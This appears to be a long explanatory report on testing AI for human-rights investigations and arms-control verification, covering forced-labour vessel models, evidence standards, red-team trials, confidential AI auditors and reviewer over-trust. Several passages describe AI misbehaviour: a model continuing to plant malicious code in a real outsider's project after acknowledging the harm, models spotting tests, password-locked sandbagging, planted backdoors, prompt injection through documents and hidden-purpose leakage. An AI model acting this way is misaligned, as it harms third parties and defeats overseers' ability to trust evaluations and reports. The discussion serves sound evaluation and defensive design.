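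In *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a "proof of concept"* (2021), Swartz, Cisneros-Montemayor and colleagues objected to the small dataset, the assumptions and the validation, and warned that the results could misinform policy. The researchers replied in *Challenges and opportunities for identifying forced labor using satellite-based fishing vessel monitoring* (McDonald, Costello and colleagues) that they had looked for a public list of vessels free of forced labour and found none. They agreed that the model needed more validation and said that "high risk" did not mean any particular probability. One of them, David Kroodsma, had already told Axios (*Space data can be used to spot possible human rights abuses*, 2020) that they were not accusing specific vessels. The critics were right about the validation, and the remaining dispute was mostly over whether such early results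 should count as a proof of concept.

Some of the same researchers later improved the method in *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries* (Joo, McDonald and colleagues, 2023). They used 72 reported cases and kept all vessels from the same report together, so that the model would not be tested on a vessel very similar to one it had trained on. The cases are yearly records, so one vessel may appear more than once.

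| Type of vessel | Reported cases | Cases the model found | Share of all records it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longliners | 40 | 40 | 79% |
| Squid jiggers | 14 | 14 | 93% |
| Purse seiners | 7 | 5 | 63% |
| Trawlers | 11 | 5 | 6% |
| All | 72 | 64 | 28% |

The perfect result for squid jiggers is weak evidence, because flagging 93% of squid jiggers at random would have a 36% chance of catching all 14 reported vessels. Flagging 79% of longliners at random would catch all 40 only about once in 11,000 tries, so the model did recognise something that the reported longliners had in common. That might be forced labour or membership of the fleets that journalists investigate most. The model caught fewer than half of the reported trawlers, but random flagging would usually have caught one at most.

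Joo and colleagues also obtained records of 53 trawlers that government inspectors had certified as meeting international labour standards. The model cleared 52 of them (98%). However, it cleared 94% of all trawlers, so choosing at random at that rate would have cleared about 50. There were no certified vessels of the other types, and a certificate based on a port visit cannot guarantee that conditions at sea meet the standards.

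Joo and colleagues treat the 28% as an upper limit on how common forced labour is. They want port authorities to use the model to choose which vessels to inspect, but say it should not serve as evidence in court. They also suggest inspecting some vessels with low or uncertain scores, which would provide the evidence both studies lack.

Suppose inspectors check 100 flagged longliners and 100 cleared ones, all chosen at random, without being told which are which. They find forced labour on 30 of the flagged vessels and 10 of the cleared ones. Since the model flags 79% of longliners, its detection probability would be about 92%, compared with 79% if the same number were flagged at random. Of every 100 flagged vessels, 70 would be false alarms. Inspectors would have to interview crew members ashore, in their own language and away from the captain, or they would miss many real cases.

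*Revealing global risks of labor abuse and illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* rates ports by combining experts' assessments of risk with records of fishing trips. Rating ports avoids singling out a vessel on thin evidence, but experts' opinions are not ground truth.

### What courts and UN inquiries require

UN inquiries often report what they have reasonable grounds to believe, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), a guide to using online material for both. It covers satellite images and government data as well as social media. OHCHR asks investigators to trace material to its original source where possible, judge how reliable that source is and verify the content.

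They also need a chain of custody, a record of who has held a file and what they did to it. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* explains that the International Criminal Court's technical rules call for this record in chronological order, along with the source's identity. Investigators commonly compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel of an image. If software crops or brightens a picture, they should keep the original and record each step.

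Another team should be able to repeat the analysis, even many years later. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader, of crimes committed in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. An investigator who uses AI to investigate abuses in Sudan today may have to explain the result in the 2040s, when the company may have withdrawn the model. A model that investigators can download and store with its settings is therefore a safer choice.

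How much the court has to trust the software depends on what the software does. If the software finds one relevant video among 100,000, a person can check the video without relying on the software. But if it sharpens a blurred image, it may add details the camera never recorded. Element AI experimented with sharpening free satellite images to reduce costs. Such images may help investigators decide where to look, but they should not be used as proof of what was there.

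A search tool can also be unfair to the accused. If it ranks documents by how strongly they suggest guilt, it may give a low rank to an order that forbade an attack on civilians. Testers should include documents that help the defence and check whether investigators find them.

### Witnesses and places without data

Openness about methods can conflict with people's safety. Cornebise and colleagues withheld their data and code because these might have revealed the locations of vulnerable villages. In November 2026 the Yale lab confirmed that Sudan's army had bombarded buildings in the city of En Nahud. The lab normally publishes detailed images, but it withheld the images and exact locations of this damage to protect civilians (allAfrica, *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan*, 2026). Investigators could give the full material to a court or to a few vetted reviewers, who could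 repeat the work without exposing anyone.

Videos carry similar risks. The angle of a shot may reveal the roof it was filmed from, and the army can use the same software as investigators to find that roof. Sensitive footage and testimony should therefore stay on computers that the investigators control. At Amnesty, only trained researchers, never volunteers, handle material that shows killings, torture or sexual violence.

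Gaps in the data affect who receives attention. Joo and colleagues collected 358 reported cases, but 286 had no usable tracking data for the relevant year. Vessels with Asian flags account for 59 of the 72 cases they used, partly because journalists and campaigners have concentrated on Asian fleets. *Open High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2022) explains that most satellite image collections centre on large cities, so charities often hear that a model has never trained on landscapes such as refugee camps. To help fill this gap, Amnesty suggested 22 locations for a new collection, including prisons and mass grave sites.

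Satellites cannot detect torture in a cellar. A map of detected abuses should therefore mark the places that nobody could examine, or readers may assume that blank areas are free of abuse.

### A trial on destroyed villages

A first trial could cover one kind of abuse in one country, such as the burning of villages. It would need 59 villages whose destruction has been verified on the ground, for example by investigators who visited after the fighting or aid workers who kept records at the time. The testers should use existing records and never send anyone into danger to complete an answer key. Villages that the same force burned on the same day should count as one case.

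The trial also needs at least 299 undamaged villages from the same regions, with similar building materials and images from the same season and satellite. Some should have changes nearby that resemble damage from an attack, such as burned fields or huts that herders have left for the season. Accidental village fires belong in a separate group. The system should label them as fires, but lose marks if it labels them as attacks.

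Two analysts should label every image independently, without seeing the system's answers or the records from the ground. Agreement on 80% of the images would be only slightly better than chance, because two analysts who each called 59 of the 358 villages destroyed at random would still agree about 72% of the time. Villages on which the analysts disagree should stay in the test, since the records from the ground show whether they were destroyed. Comparing the analysts' errors with the system's would show how many mistakes come from the images and how many from the software.

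Adding a second country, or adding bombed towns, would require a new set of cases and a separate score. Eight combinations of country and abuse would require 472 verified sites, more than investigators are likely to have. Some combinations will have to go untested, and the developers should say so.

A system that passes could then run in parallel with a working team of investigators. If it detects a possible attack in progress, the team should see the alert at once, even if that means losing a test case.

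An ethics panel should oversee the trial from the beginning and have the power to stop it without the developers' consent. It should include people from the affected communities and a specialist in protecting witnesses. Amnesty itself advises dropping a project if its risks cannot be reduced enough. Grounds for stopping might include a leak of village locations, a threat against a witness, or a demand from one of the warring parties for the list of sites. The panel should decide in advance who would keep the data if the trial stopped, because deleting it might destroy evidence that a court will need.

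## Forged evidence, confidential data and trust between rivals

A government with an intelligence service can stage evidence to mislead an AI system, which a militia that burns a village rarely does. The government can also withhold secrets from inspectors and object that the other side's software is rigged. Whatever the task, an AI system that checks such a government has to withstand deception, protect confidential data and be acceptable to both sides.

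### Evidence made to mislead

An altered satellite image or a set of forged invoices that all agree with one another could fool people as well as machines. Other deceptions, such as prompt injection, target only the software. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they are checking as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a shipping paper can act as an instruction.

In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million such attempts against 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30, though newer models may be harder to fool. Even a low success rate offers little protection if a cheat can practise in private. At one in 30, a cheat who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one text that works, and would need to submit only that one.

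People are also poor at spotting forged images by eye. In a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, 315 people tried to tell photographs of faces from computer-generated ones and were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* draws on more than 40 real cases and concludes that detection tools often fall short when the stakes are high. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, a human rights organisation, warns that faulty detection also "makes it easy to deny the real". If a detector labels a genuine satellite image a forgery, a guilty state can cite that result in its defence. Testers should therefore count the genuine images a detector rejects as well as the forgeries it accepts.

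An image's origin is usually better evidence of authenticity than its appearance. A state that can forge one picture would find it much harder to alter the archives of three satellite companies in different countries.

A forger may also want to incriminate someone else. *A Double-Edged Sword* (DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano, 2025) warns that fabricated health data could hide the origin of an outbreak, set off false alarms that waste investigators' time, or support a false accusation against a rival. The paper offers no measurements, but a trial should include forgeries made for each of these purposes.

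### A red-team trial

| What the red team tries to do | When it has succeeded |
|---|---|
| Hide a violation | The system clears the file |
| Frame an innocent party | The system reports a violation |
| Discredit true evidence | The system rejects a genuine image or document |
| Waste reviewers' time | Reviewers reach the real violation after the deadline |

Testers should first run the system on undisguised violations. Suppose it finds 57 of 60. A red team then disguises 60 similar violations, and the system finds 33. Detection has fallen from 95% to 55%, and the lower figure is the better guide to how the system would perform against a capable state. The system may sometimes miss a violation but report that the evidence looks altered or incomplete. Testers should give separate credit for these warnings, because an inspector would follow them up, but only if the system rarely gives them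 for genuine, complete files.

Measuring that requires decoys, because without them a method that flagged every model would get a perfect score. The UK's AI Security Institute used decoys in a trial of methods for catching AI models that deliberately underperform. Its red team trained five models. Some did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the others were harmless decoys. Models of both kinds could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team, which did not know which models were which, tried to identify the underperformers, and the institute studied ten detection methods.

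In a verification trial, some red teams should receive only a public description of the system, some a copy to practise on, and some the full design. Testers should report the results for each group separately. They should also record how many attempts each success took and whether the failures raised an alarm, because a trick that takes forty attempts is of little use to a state if inspectors catch it on the second. They should then check whether the trick still works after a software update, and whether a human reviewer who has the whole file notices it.

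Both teams in the institute's trial were its own staff, which is reasonable for research but would not satisfy rival governments. In a treaty trial, each side should supply a red team, and a referee whom both accept should prepare the cases and keep the answers. The developers should have no say in either. A state that intends to cheat has good reason to withhold its best methods from the trial, so the referee should also pay independent teams for successful attacks, and the parties should assume that the true detection probability may be lower than the measured one.

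### An AI auditor for secret data

A state or company may have evidence that would clear it but be unwilling to show it to a rival. In 2026 the research organisation Forethought outlined a possible solution in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Suppose a chemical company wants to convince a foreign government that it never diverted a raw material, without revealing its customers or recipes:

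1. The company and the government jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer.
2. The auditor goes through all the company's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing.
3. It writes a report that answers the questions and states how good its access was, including whether it encountered attempts to distort its conclusions.
4. Both sides receive the report, and the auditor's operator deletes the company's data.

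The auditor's statement about its access is the hardest part to get right. An auditor can notice that invoice 417 is missing between 416 and 418, but a secret project with its own accounts leaves no such gap. Forethought suggests building systems that try to detect whether they are in a real or a counterfeit environment, and measuring how often they succeed. Testers could also have referees remove one project, and every trace of it they can find, from each of 60 company archives, then give the auditor those archives mixed with 60 unaltered ones. If the auditor reports equally good access to both groups, its statement about access doesn't help detect hidden projects.

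Deleting the data would make it harder to settle any later disagreement about the report. The company could instead keep a copy and give the government its hash, the kind of code investigators use to show that nobody has altered an image. A second auditor could then confirm that it was examining the same files.

Forethought offers "low-confidence guesses" about early uses. An AI auditor might confirm that a company withheld only legally privileged documents from a court case. It might also convince investors that a business is viable without showing them detailed accounts, or show that a firm buys from ethical sources without naming its suppliers. Legal and financial audits would be better tests, because a judge or an accountant with lawful access could check the answers. Claims about suppliers could be harder to check, because the evidence may be in a distant mine or factory.

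Forethought thinks the auditor is technically difficult because the most useful versions may need to be very reliable. It also says, when discussing AI negotiators, that the security needed for high-stakes uses "isn't possible today". It still wants developers to start building prototypes now.

A related idea is to have AI compare a public institution's claims with its internal records and report contradictions. Forethought proposes testing this on well-understood cases whose documents have since become public, such as the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. This test would be cheap, but language models have almost certainly been trained on accounts of the scandal, and Enron's employees were not trying to mislead an AI system. Forethought describes the technical bar as "substantially higher" when an institution manipulates the data it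 hands over, and the confidential auditor would have to meet it.

A better trial may be another of its suggestions, in which AI would help a US inspector general's office check whether an agency had good grounds for withholding documents from the public. The office already has legal access to the documents, so its staff can check every answer. The documents are unlikely to be in the models' training data, and the agency may have a real motive to hide something.

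### Proving which model is running

After a trial, each side can record a hash of the approved model, but a matching file on a disk does not prove that the same model is producing the answers. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. When a program starts there, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a built-in key. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that users get this information from the chip, not from its operator. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype meant to let users confirm that they are dealing with a compliant model, even if its provider and auditor distrust each other.

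The proof must also cover the model's standing instructions, because a line added there could make it more lenient without changing the model itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that specifies the approved versions of the model, its instructions and the software that runs it.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners tested such hardware with confidential material from both sides. The outside evaluators could not see the Gemini model's weights, and Google could not see their test questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The questions came from a private safety benchmark and, according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), from a set that Singapore's AI safety institute had written about harmful content. A 2024 forerunner used only public material,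 according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) lists gaps that partners could tolerate but rivals probably could not. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running. The computing overhead was estimated at under 5%. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, both of which would probably take rival governments longer.

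A government that has the chip in its own building can also attack the hardware directly. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating calculations on several trusted computers of different designs and wiping their memory afterwards. If each side supplied one of the computers, different answers could reveal that one was rigged.

### Who trains the model

Proof that nobody has changed a model does not show that it was trustworthy to begin with. As with a network for confirming warheads, the side that trained the model might have built in a backdoor that makes it miss any file carrying a hidden signal. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

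The institute's password-locked models pose a similar problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that changing the prompts did not reliably bring out their full performance. Training them on a single correct example did, but it sometimes also improved models that were not deliberately underperforming. Testers who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore wrongly flag some of those models.

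Rivals could instead build the system together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as one of the more suitable areas for such cooperation, because joint development could increase trust in the result. The paper also warns that a partner could insert a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. To guard against this, it suggests developing the system in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

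### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a simpler version of this problem in the 1980s. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a disagreement about verification had delayed ratification. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how weapons scientists joined diplomats in Geneva in 1987, and the two governments decided to try their verification methods on real explosions. Scientists from both countries measured one test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

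The Americans preferred CORRTEX, which used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. On the day of the second test, a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) said the experiments had shown the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness". A government's praise for its own method is weak evidence, but the experiment helped the negotiators agree on procedures, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. Its new protocol allowed both the cable method and seismic measurements for tests with a planned size above 50 kilotons.

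The protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) shows how rivals can use equipment that only one of them built:

- The host could inspect every component of the visitors' equipment and received electrical diagrams in advance.
- If the visitors brought two identical sets in sealed containers, the host chose which one they would use and could examine the other in private for up to 30 days.
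- A device that both sides had approved blocked any signal unrelated to the measurement.
- The host could examine the equipment again after the test, and erasing its memory did not count as damage.

If the visitors hid a spying device in one of the two sets, there was a 50% chance that the host would pick that set to examine. If they did this at five tests, there was only about a 3% chance that the host would never pick a rigged set. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights, takes a similar approach. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before takeoff, and that the treaty permits only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

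Making two identical copies is easier with software than with measuring equipment, because comparing their hashes shows whether they match. But inspecting a copy is much harder with software. An engineer can find a hidden transmitter by taking a recorder apart, but nobody can reliably find a backdoor by looking through a neural network.

Two senior Soviet participants, Viktor Mikhailov and Evgeny Avrorin, later valued the contact between the scientists more than the technical results. Engineers who tested an AI system together might also learn to trust each other, but that would not make the system more trustworthy.

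### Does openness help the cheat?

If both sides may inspect a model, each can keep a copy and practise until it finds a forgery that passes. The paper *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* acknowledges this weakness in its working prototype. The prototype runs an openly available language model inside a trusted execution environment, so either party can study an identical copy. Knowing how CORRTEX worked helped a cheat less, because fooling it would have required changing how the shock wave moved through the rock, and the visiting side could take rock samples.

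Keeping the model secret from the inspected side would prevent such practice but create a new suspicion that the model's answers leak secrets. The prototype can limit each answer to yes or no, but as with warhead measurements, even that may reveal too much. One answer a week adds up to 52 bits a year, and 49 bits are enough to single out one square metre of the Earth's surface. A model with a hidden purpose could therefore reveal the location of a missile launcher within a year.

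Secret test cases, which defenders of open models can cite, prevent a model's owner from tuning it to the test. The Google pilot showed that testers can keep their questions from the owner. But a cheat can still practise on a copy of the model later, so inspectors also need to keep some of their evidence secret. A forger who knows the model perfectly but does not know which suppliers' records the inspectors hold cannot make false invoices agree with those records.

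Using several independent systems would also make deception harder. A reader of the prototype's description proposes five models from five countries, with a majority vote deciding what information leaves the box. Three of the models would have to collude to leak anything. If each model missed 10% of violations independently, the majority would miss fewer than 1%. But models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. If 5% of forgeries fooled all five models, the majority would miss at least 5% of them. A red team should therefore attack the models together, and testers should report how often the models fail on the same case.

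Human review is the remaining safeguard. Parties that the prototype flags can submit further evidence, and a public log of rejected appeals exposes repeated attempts to find a loophole. Appeals protect innocent parties, but a cheat whom the system has cleared will not appeal, so reviewers still need to check a random sample of cleared files. Secrecy rules out such a review when inspectors confirm warheads, which is another reason to prefer a simple measuring device for that job.

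## Whether success on one task justifies relying on AI for another

Suppose an AI system has found altered records at chemical plants, even after a red team tried to deceive it. Its developer now offers it to an agency that checks declarations of missiles. The argument for accepting the offer runs as follows:

1. The system did well on the first task.
2. The second task resembles the first in the ways that matter.
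3. The system will do as well when the parties know it is watching them and more is at stake.
4. The agency can therefore rely on it for the second task.

A large enough trial can establish the first premise, but only for the software version, settings and kinds of violation it covered. The second and third premises need separate evidence, and the little that exists suggests they are often false.

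### New places and new years

Software that maps damaged buildings provides some of the clearest evidence on the second premise. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues, 2025) compared eight programs on free satellite images, first on disasters that also appeared in the training data and then on disasters that did not. Each program received a score out of 1 that combines how well it finds buildings with how well it tells damaged ones from intact ones.

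The program ChangeMamba scored highest on familiar disasters, at 0.800, but fell to 0.655 and sixth place on unfamiliar ones. A simpler program fell only from 0.761 to 0.710 and came first on the unfamiliar disasters. The two tests used different disasters, so some of the drop may come from harder cases. Even so, an agency that chose its software by the first test would not have picked the best program for new disasters.

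The researchers also trained the simpler program on a single disaster and tested it on another of the same kind:

| Disaster in the test | Score after training on one similar disaster | Score after training on many disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Rosa wildfire | 0.746 | 0.747 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 0.143 | 0.403 |

Training on one wildfire was enough to prepare the program for another, because fires leave large burnt areas that look much alike. Hurricane damage is more scattered, and training on one hurricane helped very little with the next. Experts asked beforehand might well have said that two hurricanes are as similar as two wildfires, so an agency should measure how similar two tasks are instead of inferring it from their names.

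Distance matters for other kinds of image too. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) reports that a crop-mapping model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 40.2% as the test regions became less like its American training data. *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that performance on a benchmark called EarthShift dropped sharply in new regions, and that models pretrained on huge collections of satellite images were no more robust than general image models. Developers had hoped this pretraining would help. Doerksen and Kerner (2026), who created *EarthShift*, also found that no model was the most robust to every type of change. A model that performs well in a new country may therefore perform badly under some other change.

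A model can often adapt to images from a new year much more easily than to images from a new place. *Segment Anything for Satellite Imagery* (2025) used images from 2023 to train a model that outlines farm fields. The model's precision score was 16.2 out of 100 on images from early 2024, compared with 17.1 for 2023. However, field boundaries in the same region rarely move, whereas a state that hides missiles may change its buildings and routines from year to year.

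Results from real use are even scarcer. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) found only two formally documented cases in which responders used satellite damage models in a disaster, although others probably exist.

### New documents and longer jobs

Documents, like landscapes, vary widely. In 2023 Google researchers published VRDU, a test that uses political advertising records and the forms that agents of foreign governments file in the United States. They found that programs still struggled badly with page layouts that weren't in their training examples. Today's language models are much better at this, but even a small drop in accuracy matters when a form has many entries. A system that reads 99.5% of entries correctly will read a 40-entry declaration without a mistake about 82% of the time, if its errors are independent. At 97% per entry,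 this falls to about 30%.

Models can also answer a question correctly and then act against their own answer during a longer job. During a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a real person unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute recreated the situation with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the target was real and outside the test. Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when the researchers asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every trial when they let it carry on working. Six of the seven models in this experiment often acted against their own answers in this way.

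A model that passes a written exam on an inspection agreement's access rules might still break them halfway through a search of a company's files. To find out, testers have to make it carry out a full search in which the rules forbid it to open some of the files.

### What carries over and what does not

An agency that moves a system from export licences to chemical declarations can keep much of what it has built. The software that reads scanned pages may need only a short check on the new forms. The agency can reuse the queue that assigns files to reviewers and the log that records which version of the model processed which document. Its staff will already be used to opening the cited page before they accept a statement. But reviewers who found the system nearly always right about licences may check its work on declarations less carefully.

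An agency needs to measure the detection probability and the false alarm rate again in each new setting, because a threshold that worked well before can fail there. Suppose a program scores satellite images, and the agency has set the threshold so that 1% of innocent sites exceed it. In another country, dustier air and different roofs raise the scores of innocent sites by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, 3.4% of innocent sites now exceed the threshold, so false alarms among 10,000 innocent sites rise from 100 to about 340.

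A low rate of false alarms does not show that a program still detects violations, because a program that no longer recognises anything would also raise few false alarms. An agency short of time might still measure only false alarms, since doing so requires no planted violations.

These measurements would still be worth making on a ninth task even if a system had moved successfully to eight others. The sample size is the number of tasks, however many cases each one contained, and eight successes without a failure would support only the claim that the system succeeds on at least 69% of tasks like them.

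### When the other side adapts

The third premise is weakest when the first task lets opponents practise evading the model. If an agency uses one model for both export licences and missile declarations, a state's purchasing office could spend a year submitting harmless licence applications with varied wording and noting which ones drew questions. The agency could train a separate model for missile declarations, but success with licences would then be even weaker evidence that the new model works.

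A cheat will also spend more when the stakes are higher. A smuggler who expects to earn $50,000 would not pay $200,000 for a disguise, but a government protecting a weapons programme probably would.

The system may change too. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its trials, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. This update appears to have been an improvement, but an agency cannot know whether an update has made a model better or worse until it repeats its tests. If a supplier updates its model every three months and a full trial takes six, the agency will never have a valid result for the version in use. It needs a contract that lets it keep the tested version, or a model it can download and store. However, keeping the same model gives opponents longer to study its weaknesses.

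The newer Claude models recognised the test more often, which may also explain some of the improvement, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute it to better training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models examined could tell tests from real use at rates well above chance.

In a verification trial, testers can mix planted files with real ones and ask a copy of the model to pick out the planted ones. If it does clearly better than guessing, they should make the planted files more realistic before relying on the results. A model that recognises a test may still reach the same conclusions as it would in real use, but if testers can't rule out a difference, they have measured only how the system performs in tests.

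### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

Human review helps only if the reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of them wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
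|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

People also overlook events that an automated aid fails to flag. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. When a computer aid failed to alert students to certain events, they responded to only 59% of them, although the gauges were correct. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events.

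Treaty analysts' rates could be better or worse than those of radiologists or students, but the effect could still be large. Suppose a system misses 10% of violations, and a reviewer working alone would recognise 80% of those. Together they should miss only 2%. If the reviewer defers to the system and recognises only 20% of the violations it missed, they will miss 8%, even though the agency still pays for a full review.

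Reviewers could record their own conclusion before they see the system's. This takes longer, so an agency might do it for a random share of files and check whether reviewers reach different conclusions when they see the system's answer first. The agency could also measure the problem directly by planting errors. If reviewers catch 14 out of 14, this supports the claim that they catch at least 80% of errors of that kind.

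### Four steps towards reliance

The agency can increase its reliance in steps, with conditions that it sets before the first one:

| Step | Condition for starting | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of settled cases | The model cannot have memorised the outcomes | A simple program does as well |
| Parallel running, with the output hidden from staff who decide | The system beats the simple program at a fixed threshold | It misses too many planted violations, or flags more cases than staff could check |
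| Advice, with mandatory review of every case | It has found 59 out of 59 planted violations of each important kind, and reviewers have caught 14 out of 14 planted errors | Reviewers begin to miss planted errors |
| Limited reliance, with random audits | A year of advice has passed without a serious miss | An audit finds a violation that the system cleared |

At the last step, the system may close routine cases without a person reading them, but it may not accuse anyone. The agency should return the system to parallel running if there is a new version of the model, evidence of a new method of evasion, or a new task, even if it can skip some of the work on forms and logs for the new task.

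Random audits limit how much work the system can save. Suppose it closes 9,000 declarations a year. To support a claim that its error rate is below 1%, the agency would have to audit 299 of them and find no mistakes. For a rate below 0.1%, it would have to audit 2,995, a third of the work it hoped to avoid.

Audits are also slow to reveal a decline. If the system begins to close 1% of cases wrongly and staff audit 25 a month, they have a 22% chance of noticing in the first month. Planted violations give a faster warning. The agency could plant ten a month and reduce its reliance on the system whenever it misses three or more. A system that still detects 95% of violations would trigger this rule by chance about once in seven years. If its detection probability fell to 60%, the chance of triggering the rule within a month would be 83%. The agency has to update the planted violations as cheats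 change their methods, or the system may keep detecting planted violations while missing real ones.

### Judgements that should not depend on AI

Some critics would stop before the last step, or rule out AI altogether for the most serious treaty judgements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) provides a reason, although its subject is military AI. It notes that treaty checks have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. For example, inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour by an AI system in advance. A government accused on the basis of a neutron count can ask for another measurement and dispute the physics, but it has much less to examine if the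 accusation rests on a neural network's output.

Defenders of AI reply that human analysts also make mistakes and cannot read everything. Analysts wrongly believed that Iraq still held banned weapons in 2003, and the test-ban network's analysts left out many small American earthquakes that software found. AI should therefore be compared with how well analysts actually perform.

This reply is strong when the software is used for searching and sorting, but weak when it is used to support an accusation. A government should be able to prove a breach from documents and measurements that people have checked, without citing the software's conclusion, even if the software found the documents.

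It is harder to keep AI from influencing a finding that nothing is wrong. If software selects 500 of 50,000 documents for analysts to read, their finding also depends on what is in the 49,500 they never opened. Banning the software would not solve this, because the analysts would still leave most of the documents unread. The agency can at least publish, with its finding, how many documents people read, how the software chose them, and what a random audit of the rest found.
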